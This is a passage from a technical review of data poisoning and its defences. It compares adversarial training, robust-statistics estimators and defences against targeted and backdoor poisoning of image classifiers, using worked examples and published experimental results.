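Fu and colleagues' noise behaves the same way once the defender's budget matches the poisoner's. Tao and colleagues trained on it at 8/255 and measured 85.63 per cent clean accuracy, above the 82.17 per cent from unpoisoned data, but only 33.09 per cent robust accuracy. So noise that makes the data nearly useless to a defender with a small budget gives one with a larger budget a model that is accurate on clean data but not robust. The hypocritical noise took 36 minutes to generate, while Fu and colleagues' took more than 22 hours.

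This attack also has to poison most of the training set. Against a weaker evasion attack than AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 50.63 per cent with clean data, 43.66 per cent with 80 per cent of the images poisoned, and 37.61 per cent with all of them poisoned. Poisoning 20 per cent of the images did almost no harm, with robust accuracy at 50.56 per cent.

### How large the defender's budget must be

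Suppose the poisoner moves each training input by at most ε, and an evasion attacker will later move each test input by at most τ. Let x be a clean input, x̂ its poisoned version and x′ any input the evasion attacker could make from x. By the triangle inequality,

‖x′ − x̂‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖ + ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ τ + ε.

Every such x′ therefore lies within ε + τ of the poisoned input. The largest loss within ε + τ of x̂ is at least the largest loss within τ of x, and averaging over the data gives, for every model,

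adversarial risk on clean data with budget τ ≤ adversarial risk on poisoned data with budget ε + τ.

When τ = 0, this is the earlier theorem about clean risk. When τ = ε, it is the rule Tao and colleagues prove. Under that rule, a defender facing a poison of size ε needs robustness 2ε on the poisoned data to get robustness ε on clean data.

No smaller budget works in every case. In the toy problem with the number 0, suppose the poisoner moves the point to 1 and the learner guesses 1. An evasion attacker with a budget of 1 can move the original point to −1, which gives the learner a loss of 2. A training budget of 2 covers every position from −1 to 3, so the worst-case training loss is also 2 and the bound is exact. A training budget of 1.5 gives a worst-case training loss of only 1.5, which is less than the loss the attacker can cause.

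Some data sets need a smaller budget than the general rule gives. In the model with weak features, Tao and colleagues prove that a budget of ε plus the original mean of the weak features is enough against the hypocritical shift. With these numbers, that budget is 0.03 (the last row of the table), compared with 0.04 under the general rule. Below 0.03, the learner still gives every weak feature some weight.

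On CIFAR-10 the rule gives a budget of 16/255. Tao and colleagues tried budgets between 8/255 and 16/255, and 14/255 worked best for ordinary adversarial training. It raised robust accuracy on the poisoned data from 35.44 to 48.63 per cent, slightly above the 46.99 per cent that the usual budget gave on clean data. Clean accuracy fell from 88.07 to 80.00 per cent. They recommend about 1.5 to 1.75 times the poisoner's budget, and acknowledge that finding the right value takes many training runs. Comparing those runs also requires some trustworthy clean images, which a victim of poisoning may not have.

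Like the theorem for clean risk, the rule gives only a weak guarantee if the adversarial risk is high. Any point within 2ε of a poisoned input is within 3ε of the clean one, so the defender can count on a low adversarial risk at 2ε only if some model withstands evasion attacks of size 3ε (here 24/255) on clean data. At a third of that size, the model trained on clean data fails on more than half of the test images.

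The derivation also ignores sampling error. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that even without poison, guaranteeing robustness ε on new data typically requires a training budget somewhat above ε. Their guarantee also allows separately for the difference between a finite sample and the distribution it came from.

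### Making the classes overlap

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, attack clean accuracy with perturbations that stay within the defender's budget. They train a reference network and find the centroid of each class in its internal features. They then perturb each training image in one of two ways, described in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025). "Push" moves the image's features away from the centroid of its own class, and "pull" moves them towards the centroid of the nearest other class. Both make images from different classes share features, which Wen and colleagues call entangled.

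The attack lowered the clean accuracy of adversarially trained models by 13.31 percentage points when both budgets were 8/255. Wen and colleagues say this is seven times the effect of existing poisons and equivalent to discarding 83 per cent of the training data. The second comparison is plausible, because Tao and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 82.17 per cent with all the clean images and 70.99 per cent with a fifth of them. In more recent tests by Zhu and colleagues, the entangled poison lowered accuracy by a little over 9 points.

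The theorem holds in this case, but the adversarial risk on entangled data is high, so the theorem no longer implies a low clean risk. The earlier example of two normally distributed classes, with means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 2, shows how severe this problem can be.

- On clean data the best threshold is 0, with an error of 31 per cent. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.6 finds the same threshold.
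- A poisoner with a budget of 0.6 moves the means to −0.4 and 0.4. Ordinary training on these data still finds the threshold at 0, so the clean error stays at 31 per cent.
- Adversarial training on the poisoned data assumes a further shift of 0.6, which carries the means past each other. The threshold at 0 now has an adversarial risk of 54 per cent. Giving every input the same label has a risk of only 50 per cent, so the learner does that, and its clean error is 50 per cent.

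Neither shift alone is large enough to merge the classes, but together they total 1.2, which is more than the distance of 1 from each mean to the midpoint. In this example, the defence causes all of the damage. Real images have many more features that a model can use, which may be why the measured losses are closer to 10 points.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, try to create overlap directly. They estimate the probability of each label at a training point from the labels of the other points, giving nearby points more weight. They use these probabilities to estimate the Bayes error, then move the points by gradient steps to raise it, keeping each point within its budget. Their attack thus approximates the max-min problem in which the poisoner looks for the least favourable distribution and the classifier can have any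 shape.

They prove that, with small enough steps, the estimated Bayes error never ends up below its starting value, and they interpret a higher Bayes error as a lower ceiling on any model's accuracy. But this ceiling applies to accuracy on poisoned inputs. In the example with normal distributions, the poison raises the Bayes error from 31 to 42 per cent, yet ordinary training still finds the best classifier for clean data. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the data are unlearnable, and the support for the method comes from its experiments.

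### Why validation on poisoned data can mislead

Developers usually hold back part of the data set to test a model on examples it has not seen. If the whole data set is poisoned, the model can score better on this test than it would on clean data. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) helps to explain why by studying the robust generalisation gap, which is a model's adversarial risk on new data minus its adversarial risk on the training set.

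Their tool is on-average stability, which measures how much the adversarial loss on a new example z falls, on average, when z replaces one training example and the model is retrained. If the average fall is at most s, the gap is also at most s, because a model that benefits little from having seen an example has similar loss on training examples and new ones. Wang, Liu and Gao bound s for training by gradient steps. When the adversarial loss is convex in θ, part of their bound grows with the training budget. The rest depends on the data, and is smaller when the gradients vary less between examples and when the initial model's adversarial risk is closer to the best achievable. Earlier bounds left out the data distribution, so they could not reflect the effect of a poison.

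Poisons that make images easy to classify can reduce the terms that depend on the data. In experiments with a training budget of 4/255, Wang, Liu and Gao poisoned both the training and test images. Huang and colleagues' noise, Fu and colleagues' noise and the hypocritical perturbations all narrowed the gap. On CIFAR-100, a larger budget for the hypocritical perturbations narrowed the gap further, but robust test accuracy fell.

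A small gap between training and validation results is therefore no evidence that a model will be robust on clean data. The analysis explains the small gap but doesn't predict the loss of robustness, because its bounds compare poisoned data with other poisoned data. Wang, Liu and Gao describe the analysis as only a partial solution.

### Which side has the better results

Whether adversarial training defeats these poisons depends on each side's perturbation budget and on whether the defender needs robustness or only clean accuracy. If both budgets are 8/255 and only clean accuracy matters, the defender has the advantage. Adversarial training keeps accuracy above 80 per cent against most poisons, although the strongest in the 2026 comparison by Zhu and colleagues, their own MI-UE, reduced it to about 71 per cent. If robustness matters, the poisoner has the advantage at equal budgets, but the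 defender can offset it by training at about 14/255 and giving up some clean accuracy. A poisoner with twice the defender's budget can ruin both clean accuracy and robustness. These results all assume that the poisoner alters every training image, and the defender's results improve quickly as clean images are added.

The defender has the advantage of choosing the training budget after the poisoner has released the images. The noise of Fu and colleagues protects less as this budget grows, so a defender can weaken it by using a larger budget than Fu and colleagues prepared for. Wang and colleagues designed DUNE, their 2026 attack, to survive a wider range of defences by combining ordinary noise with colour shifts. DUNE assigns each class a wrong label, a fixed number of places down the list of classes. Gradient steps then find ordinary noise that makes several pretrained networks predict the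 wrong label, and a separate gradient-free search finds colour shifts with the same effect. Adversarial training recovers little accuracy against the combination, so poisoners currently get better results than defenders when colour shifts are allowed.

Other defences can still defeat a poison that survives adversarial training. Wang and colleagues report that JPEG compression and noise removal with image-generating models defeat existing poisons confined to a per-pixel budget, and they list the noise of Fu and colleagues among those at risk. Neither defence depends on the theorem or requires the defender to guess ε.

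## Estimating a mean from contaminated data

Most of the image poisons change every training example slightly. An attacker who controls only a few examples usually changes them a lot, and worst-case training is then a much weaker defence. The simplest case is estimating a mean. Suppose ten people report a quantity whose true value is 0. Nine report 0, and an attacker replaces the tenth report with 100. The learner chooses one number θ, with squared error as the loss, and does well if θ is close to 0.

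Two fields offer "robust" methods for problems like this. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the statistician Peter Huber coined the term "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that resist outliers. Distributionally robust optimisation, by contrast, now means minimising the worst expected loss over a set of distributions. The two approaches can give very different answers on the ten reports.

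### Attacks before and after the decision

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difference between the two to timing. Distributionally robust optimisation is a min-max problem in which the learner chooses θ from clean data before the distribution changes.

In robust statistics, the attacker contaminates the data first. The learner sees the result, chooses θ and is judged on the clean distribution. Because the damage is already done, the learner can try to undo it by choosing the most favourable corrected distribution Q:

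min over θ of [ min over Q of the expected loss under Q ].

Blanchet and colleagues call the min-max approach pessimistic and the min-min approach optimistic. They motivate the optimistic approach with a max-min game in which the learner picks an estimator after the contamination. Taken literally, that game is too easy because the clean distribution is fixed, so the learner could pick an estimator that ignores the data and always returns the right answer. The game therefore doesn't prove that the optimistic approach works, though it does explain why a learner might be optimistic.

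### The pessimistic answer

The mean of the ten reports is 10. The mean squared error of any guess θ is (θ − 10)² + 900, so the root mean squared error is lowest at θ = 10, where it is 30.

Now let an adversary choose any distribution in the 2-Wasserstein ball of radius r, which means that the root mean square of the moves is at most r. By the triangle inequality, the moves can raise the root mean squared error by at most r. The adversary achieves this by pushing every point away from θ in proportion to its distance from θ. The worst-case loss is therefore

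( √((θ − 10)² + 900) + r )².

In the matching regression formula from Stefansson and colleagues, the size of the weights multiplies the radius r. Here nothing multiplies r, so the best θ is 10 for every radius.

With r = 3, the worst distribution increases every report's distance from 10 by a tenth. The nine honest reports move to −1 and the planted one moves to 109. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) warns that the worst-case distribution usually pushes outlying points further out, which magnifies their influence. The stretched data still have a mean of 10, so a learner who moved second would also choose 10, the same wrong answer as a learner who moved first. The robust and poisoning values are both 33² = 1,089, so the duality gap is zero.

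A per-point budget, as in adversarial training, does slightly better. If each report can move by up to r, the worst squared error for a report at distance e from θ is

(e + r)² = e² + 2re + r².

Suppose 90% of the reports are 0 and an attacker plants the other 10% at 100. A learner who assumes that each report x may have been shifted by up to a budget r chooses the estimate θ that minimises the average of (|x − θ| + r)², which expands to (x − θ)² + 2r|x − θ| + r². The mean minimises the average of the first term and the median minimises the average of the second, so the best estimate lies between them, at 10 − 0.8r, until it reaches 0 at r = 12.5. If the attacker plants 1,000 instead of 100, the learner needs a budget of 125 to get back to 0. For any fixed budget, a single report that is distant enough can move the estimate as far as the attacker likes.

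Statisticians measure this weakness by an estimator's breakdown point, the smallest share of altered data that can make the estimate arbitrarily bad. The breakdown point is 1/n for the mean of n observations and about one half for the median.

### Optimistic answers

Suppose the learner may reassign one tenth of the data to make its loss as small as possible. At θ = 0, it moves the planted report to 0 and the loss is zero. No other θ achieves this, so the estimate is 0, and the learner has in effect ignored the largest error. *Optimistic Robust Optimization With Applications To Machine Learning* (2017) shows that ignoring a fixed number of the largest squared errors in regression is the same as least trimmed squares, an established method for resisting outliers.

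The median also has a min-min form, which Blanchet and colleagues credit to Jiang and Xie. The learner chooses a weight ωᵢ for each squared error eᵢ² to minimise the weighted total, subject to Σ 1/ωᵢ = n². The best weights are inversely proportional to |eᵢ|, so distant points count for less. The total then equals the square of the mean absolute error, which the median minimises.

A gentler version lets the learner correct any observation, with a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. *An integrated perspective of robustness in regression* (Okuno, 2024) extends a proof that this is equivalent to using Huber's loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

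| Estimator | Planted report at 100 | Planted report at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 100 |
| Worst case over a 2-Wasserstein ball of any radius | 10 | 100 |
| Worst case when each report moves by up to 5 | 6 | 96 |
| Huber's loss, linear beyond an error of 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Best case when the learner reassigns one tenth | 0 | 0 |

Optimism fails if the learner can make only the wrong kind of correction. Suppose it may choose the most favourable distribution in a 2-Wasserstein ball of radius r. For r below 30, the best-case loss is the worst-case formula with r subtracted instead of added, and its minimum is still at 10. The ball limits the average squared distance that reports move, so the learner reduces the loss more by moving every report a little towards 10 than by moving one a long way. Reassigning a tenth of the data works because the limit is then on how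 many reports move, and each can move any distance.

The learner must also allow for enough contamination. If the attacker plants two reports of 100 among eight zeros, a learner who may reassign only one report returns 11.1, the mean of the other nine. If five reports are 0 and five are 100, a learner who may reassign half the data can fit 0 and 100 equally well.

### Small moves and long moves

Adversarial training works against many image poisons because the clean images lie in a small ball around the poisoned ones. The ball around the ten reports would have to be much larger to contain the clean data, with a per-point budget of 100 or a 2-Wasserstein radius of √(0.1 × 100²) ≈ 31.6.

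With that second radius, the worst-case loss is still an upper bound on the clean loss. The estimate of 10 has a clean loss of 100 and a worst-case loss of about 3,800. But the ball now contains so many distributions worse than the clean one that minimising the worst case doesn't bring the estimate any closer to 0.

The outlier-resistant estimators have the opposite weakness. If the attacker shifts all ten reports from 0 to 1, the median is 1, and reassigning one tenth of the data doesn't help because the reports all agree. The pessimistic estimate is also 1. Pessimism can do more for an image classifier, which can switch to stronger features, than for a learner estimating a single number, which has no other features to use.

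### What the learner knows about clean data

In *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) object that min-min estimators are justified indirectly, by their resemblance to procedures already known to work. They start instead from the set of all clean distributions that could plausibly have produced the observed data, given that an attacker may have moved a share α of the probability anywhere. They prove that their version of this set is the smallest that contains the true distribution with the required reliability.

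If the learner assumes nothing about the clean distribution, this set includes distributions that place a share α of their probability at any point, so the worst-case expected loss is infinite if the loss is unbounded. Even with a bounded loss, the worst case tends to emphasise the examples with the largest losses, which are the ones a statistician would suspect of being contaminated.

Chan and colleagues blame the missing assumptions rather than the pessimism. The learner can't prove from the ten numbers alone that 100 is false. Suppose the learner also knows that clean reports never differ by more than 2 and that the attacker changed at most one. Then the false report must be the 100, and the value it replaced must lie between −2 and 2. A learner who prepares for the worst of these possibilities chooses 0, the same answer as the optimist.

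Chan and colleagues prove a more general result for families such as normal distributions with an unknown mean and known spread. Their set, once restricted to the family, is never wider than a confidence interval built on Huber's 1964 estimator and can be narrower. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* likewise finds that, with unlimited data, worst-case estimation is optimal if the adversary can choose only plausible clean distributions.

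Optimistic estimators need assumptions too. Blanchet and colleagues cite a guarantee for estimating a mean in d dimensions when the clean distribution has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. The learner may correct the data only to "resilient" distributions, whose means barely change when a small share of the probability is deleted. If σ measures the spread and ε is the contaminated share, the error is, with high probability, at most a constant times

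σ × ( ε√(log(1/ε)) + √(d/n) ),

leaving out a term for the desired level of confidence. (The printed formula has log ε, which is negative.) More data shrinks the second term but not the first. No estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

### Combining the two approaches

*Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps the optimistic min-min problem but uses a transport cost that grows more slowly than distance, for example as its square root. Moving the planted report from 100 to 0 then has the same total cost as moving all ten reports by 1 each. With squared distance, it would have the same cost as moving all ten by 31.6 each. The square-root cost therefore favours a few long moves, which suits correcting outliers.

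For estimating a centre with absolute errors, the algorithm repeats three steps.

1. Sort the observations by their distance from the current estimate.
2. Starting with the furthest, move each one all the way onto the estimate until the budget runs out.
3. Update the estimate using the observations that did not move.

Blanchet and colleagues tested a regression version on nearly 2,000 sets of US stock option prices that contained significant outliers. The task was to predict implied volatility, a measure of how much the market expects a price to vary. The mean percentage error was 29.4 per cent for ordinary smoothing, 23.6 per cent for removing outliers before smoothing, and 22.5 per cent for the new method, which corrects outliers during the fit. Removing outliers first therefore achieved most of the new method's improvement over ordinary smoothing. The new method uses the mathematics of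 distributionally robust optimisation, but it doesn't protect against changes after training.

*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) covers data sets in which many points have moved a little and a few have moved a lot. Its attacker first shifts the data by a Wasserstein distance of at most ρ, then replaces a share ε of the points with arbitrary values. The paper measures the distance between two distributions after discarding the share ε that would have to move farthest. By this measure, the ten reports are at distance 0 from the clean data when ε is one tenth.

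The learner then minimises the worst-case loss over all distributions that are within ρ of the data and have limited spread. When the loss changes at a limited rate and the clean data have variance of at most 1 in every direction, the excess clean risk is at most of the order of ρ + √(dε). Nietert and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general. If the loss depends on only k combinations of the features, √(kε) replaces √(dε). With 100 features, 1 per cent contamination and k = 1, this lowers the second term from 1 to 0.1.

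*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) argues that this approach is still sensitive to outliers in the training data. As ρ shrinks to zero, the learner minimises the average loss over the fraction 1 − ε of the data with the highest loss. In the planted example, it discards one of the uncontaminated zeros and keeps the 100, which gives an estimate of 11.1, even worse than the mean.

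However, their version of the problem leaves out the limit on spread. If the learner also requires the mean squared distance from 0 to be at most 1, no allowed distribution puts more than 0.01 per cent of its probability on 100, and the estimate falls to 0.01. The learner could get the centre, here 0, from a trimmed mean, as Nietert and colleagues do. So their method can resist the planted report, but only if the learner has a good idea of how spread out clean data should be.

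Li and colleagues handle the two kinds of error separately. An attacker replaces a share ε of the training data, and the clean distribution shifts by up to ρ before the model is used. For linear models with suitable losses, including absolute error and the hinge loss, preparing for the shift again amounts to penalising the size of the weights. The algorithm minimises the penalised loss, using an outlier-resistant estimate wherever an update needs an average over the training inputs. The error in the worst-case loss grows in proportion to √ε and doesn't depend on the number of features, although the amount of data needed does. The method excludes squared error because its worst case over a 1-Wasserstein ball is infinite.

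Separating the errors is harder when the later shift changes the mix of people. A learner who wants to protect a small group gives more weight to examples with large losses, but outliers have large losses too. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) notes that worst-case learning alone may fail when both the shift and outliers are present.

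### The cost of optimism on clean data

If nobody has tampered with the data, the 100 may be the most important observation. Suppose the numbers are insurance claims, and one customer in ten claims 100. The average claim is 10, but an insurer who set premiums using the median would charge nothing. An estimator that reassigns one tenth of the data would make the same mistake.

Optimism can also make an estimate less precise when the clean data contain no extreme values. In large samples from a normal distribution, the variance of the median is about 1.57 times that of the mean, so the median needs about 57 per cent more data to be equally precise. Okuno describes this as a trade-off in regression, where optimistic methods reduce the bias that outliers cause but generally increase the variance of the estimate, while pessimistic methods do roughly the reverse.

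Huber's loss, which switches from quadratic to linear at 1.345 standard deviations, needs only about 5 per cent more data than the mean for the same accuracy when the data are normal. It still limits the influence of any single observation, so it suits a learner who expects symmetric data and suspects a few bad points. It would not help the insurer, whose rare large claims are genuine.

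## Targeted poisons and backdoors in image classifiers

Using the median can remove the influence of a planted report of 100 because the report is far from the others. A targeted poisoner avoids creating such obvious outliers. The attacker alters perhaps 1 per cent of the training images, each too slightly for anyone to notice, and leaves their labels correct, so that the trained network will mislabel one particular test image.

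### The wrong inner problem

Let x* be the target image and y* the wrong label that the attacker wants for it. The attacker's problem is

min over δ of ℓ(θ̂(δ); x*, y*),

where θ̂(δ) is the model that best fits the poisoned images xᵢ + δᵢ with their original labels yᵢ. The inner problem of adversarial training instead makes each training image as hard as possible to classify. A targeted poisoner doesn't need hard training images. The altered images only have to pull the parameters towards values that mislabel x*. In the gradient-matching attack, for example, the attacker adjusts the poisons until the gradient they produce during training points the same way as the gradient from x* with the label y*. Fitting the poisons then moves the network much as training on the mislabelled target would, although the target is never in the training set.

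The theorem by Tao and colleagues helps little here because it bounds an average, and misclassifying one of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, found that ordinary adversarial training stops most targeted poisons but greatly reduces accuracy. In one test, where the victim retrained only the last layer of a network, adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 5 per cent, but accuracy fell from 92 to 78 per cent.

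### Training on simulated poisons

Geiping and colleagues replace the inner problem of adversarial training with the attacker's own problem. The defender can't subtract the perturbations without knowing the target and the poisons, so for each batch of images, the training loop attacks randomly chosen stand-in targets.

1. Assign each image to a poison group with probability s, and use the remaining images as targets.
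2. Choose a wrong label for the targets. With gradient matching, this is the most common label in the poison group.
3. Perturb the poison group within the budget, using a known poisoning attack, so that training on it would push the current network towards giving the targets the wrong label.
4. Recombine the two groups, restore every image's correct label and update the network on the whole batch.

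A real gradient-matching attacker takes about 250 optimisation steps on a substitute network. The defender takes only five steps per batch, but can take them on the actual network as it trains.

The next table gives the success rates for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with s = 0.75. Where possible, the attackers knew about the defence and prepared their poisons on a network trained with it. The last column gives the rates when the defender simulated gradient matching, whichever attack the poisoner used.

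| Attack | Part of the network trained | No defence | Same attack simulated | Gradient matching simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | All, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | All, from scratch | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All, from a pretrained start | 80% | 0% | 8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer | 100% | 15% | 0% |
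| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer | 56% | 25% | 3% |

Most of these figures come from 20 trials, so a difference of 5 or 10 points may be due to chance, but the drop from the undefended column is far too large to be. Against gradient matching, the defence reduced accuracy from 92.0 to 88.3 per cent and increased training time from 16 minutes to over four hours.

The Bullseye Polytope and Poison Frogs attacks alter images so that their features inside the network resemble the target's. Geiping and colleagues plotted these features and found that the defended network assigned the target's own label to poisons close to the target, as if they were ordinary mislabelled images.

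Training on simulated poisons was not the best defence in every setting. In the last-layer test where adversarial training reduced accuracy by 14 points, it reduced accuracy by only about 3, but 10 per cent of attacks still succeeded. Two filters that look for unusual internal features stopped every attack with almost no loss of accuracy. That test favoured filters, because the poisons clustered around the target and the researchers set the filters up with the number of poisons.

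Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, later tested the defence on gradient-matching poisons from 100 published data sets, with a poisoning budget of 8/255. The attack success rate fell from 25 per cent to 4 per cent with s = 0.25 and to zero with s = 0.75. At 16/255, 35 per cent of attacks still succeeded with s = 0.25.

Their own defence took 19 minutes, compared with around two hours for simulated poisons. They found that when a network trains from scratch, only about 8 per cent of the poisons are responsible for the attack's success, and the gradients of these poisons drift away from those of other images in their class. The defence drops examples with isolated gradients every few passes through the data, which cut the attack's success rate to about 1 per cent with 89 per cent accuracy. But the attackers in these tests had not designed their images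 to evade it, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could choose images whose gradients stay clustered. They also found that longer training made undefended networks more vulnerable. The attack's success rate rose from 25 per cent after 40 passes to 45 per cent after 200. They tested simulated poisons on CIFAR-10 only with the shorter schedule.

### Why a patch escapes the budget

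A backdoor attacker often uses a visible trigger, such as a small black-and-white checkerboard in the corner of an image. On a scale from 0 to 1, turning a black pixel white is a change of 1, which is about 32 times a per-pixel budget of 8/255.

The patch is still outside the ball when distance is measured by Euclidean length. A 3 × 3 patch covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Changing all 27 of its colour values from 0 to 1 moves the image by √27 ≈ 5.2, whereas changing every colour value in the image by 8/255 moves it by only 1.7.

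A defender cannot just raise the budget to match. Even a budget of 0.5, half of what it takes to turn a black pixel white, lets the simulated adversary turn every image into the same uniform grey, which leaves nothing to learn from.

Many backdoor attackers also put the trigger on images from other classes and relabel them as the target class. The changed labels put these examples outside the ball, no matter how faint the trigger is. Even if the guarantee applied, it would cover only clean risk.

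Geiping and colleagues tried replacing the small perturbations in their training loop with simulated patches. Without a defence, a 4 × 4 trigger on 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 succeeded 70 per cent of the time when it was a noise pattern and 80 per cent when it was a Firefox logo. Searching for the worst patch took six hours and left success rates of 63 and 80 per cent. CutMix, an existing augmentation method that pastes in a piece of another training image and adjusts the label to match, lowered both to about 26 per cent. It took no extra time and hardly affected accuracy. The search may have failed because it used a poor objective or got stuck, so the result is better evidence of how hard the inner problem is than of whether worst-case training works in principle.

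### Backdoors that adversarial training makes easier

Adversarial training can make a backdoor more effective. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) put a small sticker on training images of the target class and left the labels correct. They trained one network normally and another adversarially, with perturbation budgets of 0.3 for handwritten digits and 8/255 for photographs.

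| Data set | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 17.2% | 67.2% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 55.5% |

The attacker also needed less poisoned data and a smaller trigger against the adversarially trained network. When Weng and colleagues reduced the poisoned share from 5 to 1 per cent on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate fell to 15.2 per cent with ordinary training but only to 88.9 per cent with adversarial training. A single-pixel trigger succeeded 31.1 per cent of the time with ordinary training and 69.8 per cent with adversarial training. A training method that certifies robustness also helped the attacker, raising the success rate on the digits from 36.3 to 92.4 per cent.

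Their explanation is that an adversarially trained network relies more on strong features, and a sticker that always appears with the same label is a strong feature.

This effect can be large in the earlier model with one strong feature and 40,000 weak ones. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to 10 per cent of the positive class, and a similar pattern occurs by chance in 0.1 per cent of the negative class. The trigger is then 100 times as common among positive examples as among negative ones. When the trigger is present, a logistic classifier fitted to enough data will therefore add ln 100 ≈ 4.6 to the log-odds that an example is positive.

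- **Ordinary training.** The log-odds of a negative example average −10, with a standard deviation of 4.5. The trigger raises the average to −5.4, and 11 per cent of triggered negative examples cross zero and get the wrong label.
- **Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02.** The weak features lose all their weight. The strong feature alone gives an average of −2 and a standard deviation of 2. The trigger raises the average to 2.6, and about 90 per cent of triggered negative examples get the wrong label.

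The trigger contributes almost the same amount in both cases. Adversarial training has removed most of the evidence that would have outweighed it.

The direct evidence for this mechanism in real networks is weaker. Weng and colleagues present saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the prediction. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained network's maps more closely follow the shapes that people notice. But some of their other results are harder to explain this way. A trigger that sets the blue channel to zero in a small region also worked better after adversarial training, although they describe it as non-robust. On CIFAR-10, adding layers that denoise the network's internal features raised backdoor success to 99.6 per cent without making the network robust at all.

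The paper's NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) questioned the framing as a trade-off between two kinds of robustness. The reviewer preferred the narrower claim that robust models rely on different features, and so pick up triggers more readily when the triggers are consistent with the class.

A feature that the network relies on heavily may also be easier to find after training. One defence reconstructs possible triggers from a trained network and retrains the network to ignore them. When the trigger was a complex watermark on CIFAR-10 images, the attack still succeeded after this defence 39.3 per cent of the time on an ordinarily trained network and 1.2 per cent of the time on an adversarially trained one. But the first network was trained on mislabelled poisons and the second on correctly labelled ones, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

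### Different triggers and larger budgets

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with more kinds of trigger and several budgets. When the poisoned images were correctly labelled and carried a 3 × 3 checkerboard trigger, attack success rose with the budget, reaching 100 per cent at 12/255. At 16/255 it fell to almost zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70 per cent.

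Gao and colleagues are not quite right to conclude that the 2020 study by Weng and colleagues was incomplete because it ignored the size of the budget. Weng and colleagues had tried 16/255 in their supplement and still found 100 per cent success on CIFAR-10. The two groups used different networks and training settings, and may also have used different amounts of poison. Gao and colleagues altered 0.5 per cent of the training set, while Weng and colleagues report 5 per cent without making clear whether this is a share of the training set or of the target class. For ImageNet it must be a share of the class, because each class holds only about 0.1 per cent of the images.

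The fall at 16/255 also needs an explanation, because the logistic example does not account for it. In that example, the trigger loses its weight once the simulated adversary has a budget of 0.5, enough to move it halfway from present to absent. A change of 16/255 is only 0.063, far too small to blur a black-and-white patch.

Gao and colleagues got better results with a different kind of perturbation. In spatial adversarial training, the adversary moves pixels instead of changing their values, which badly distorts a patch. A small spatial budget brought the checkerboard attack's success close to zero while accuracy stayed at about 85 per cent.

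The results reversed for triggers that cover the whole image. One attack blends a picture of Hello Kitty into each poisoned photograph at 10 per cent opacity. Adversarial training with a per-pixel budget of 4/255 cut the attack's success rate to below 5 per cent, with accuracy of about 87 per cent, while spatial training did not remove the backdoor. Random noise of 16/255 gave similar accuracy but left a success rate of 31 per cent.

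At this opacity, the blended picture can change a colour value by up to 0.1, or about 25/255. The defence therefore worked with roughly a sixth of the budget needed to undo the largest possible change. Undoing a patch would take 64 times the defence's budget. As with availability poisons, a defender may not have to reverse the whole perturbation to make the model less likely to learn a feature, but the budget must still be comparable in size to the perturbation.

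A defender who doesn't know the trigger can combine the two kinds of perturbation. In their 2022 preprint, Gao and colleagues tested this against seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and reduced the average attack success rate from 97.2 to 2.4 per cent. Average accuracy fell from 94.4 to 81.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 75.9 to 56.2 per cent on CIFAR-100. In the later version, they report that the combination no longer fully removes a checkerboard backdoor when the attacker poisons 5 or 10 per cent of the data.

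The preprint also tests an attack in which the poisoned training images contain only small perturbations and the trigger patch first appears at test time. With perturbations of up to 16/255, this attack succeeded 48.7 per cent of the time against ordinary training and 2.5 per cent against adversarial training with a budget of 8/255. The patch was as far outside the perturbation ball as any other, but no training image contained it, so the network could not learn it as a strong feature. Gao and colleagues are more cautious and suspect that their attack failed to solve a hard optimisation problem.

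### Faint triggers with wrong labels

For triggers that do fit within the budget, a short argument limits what a backdoor can achieve even when the labels are wrong. Suppose the attacker alters and mislabels a share q of the data. For any model,

error under evasion attacks on clean data ≤ error under evasion attacks on poisoned data + q.

This holds because the remaining examples are the same in both data sets, and the altered ones can add at most q. Putting a faint trigger on a test image is itself an evasion attack, so a model with low error under attack on the poisoned data cannot have a backdoor that works on most images. To resist the trigger, the model has to get the mislabelled examples wrong.

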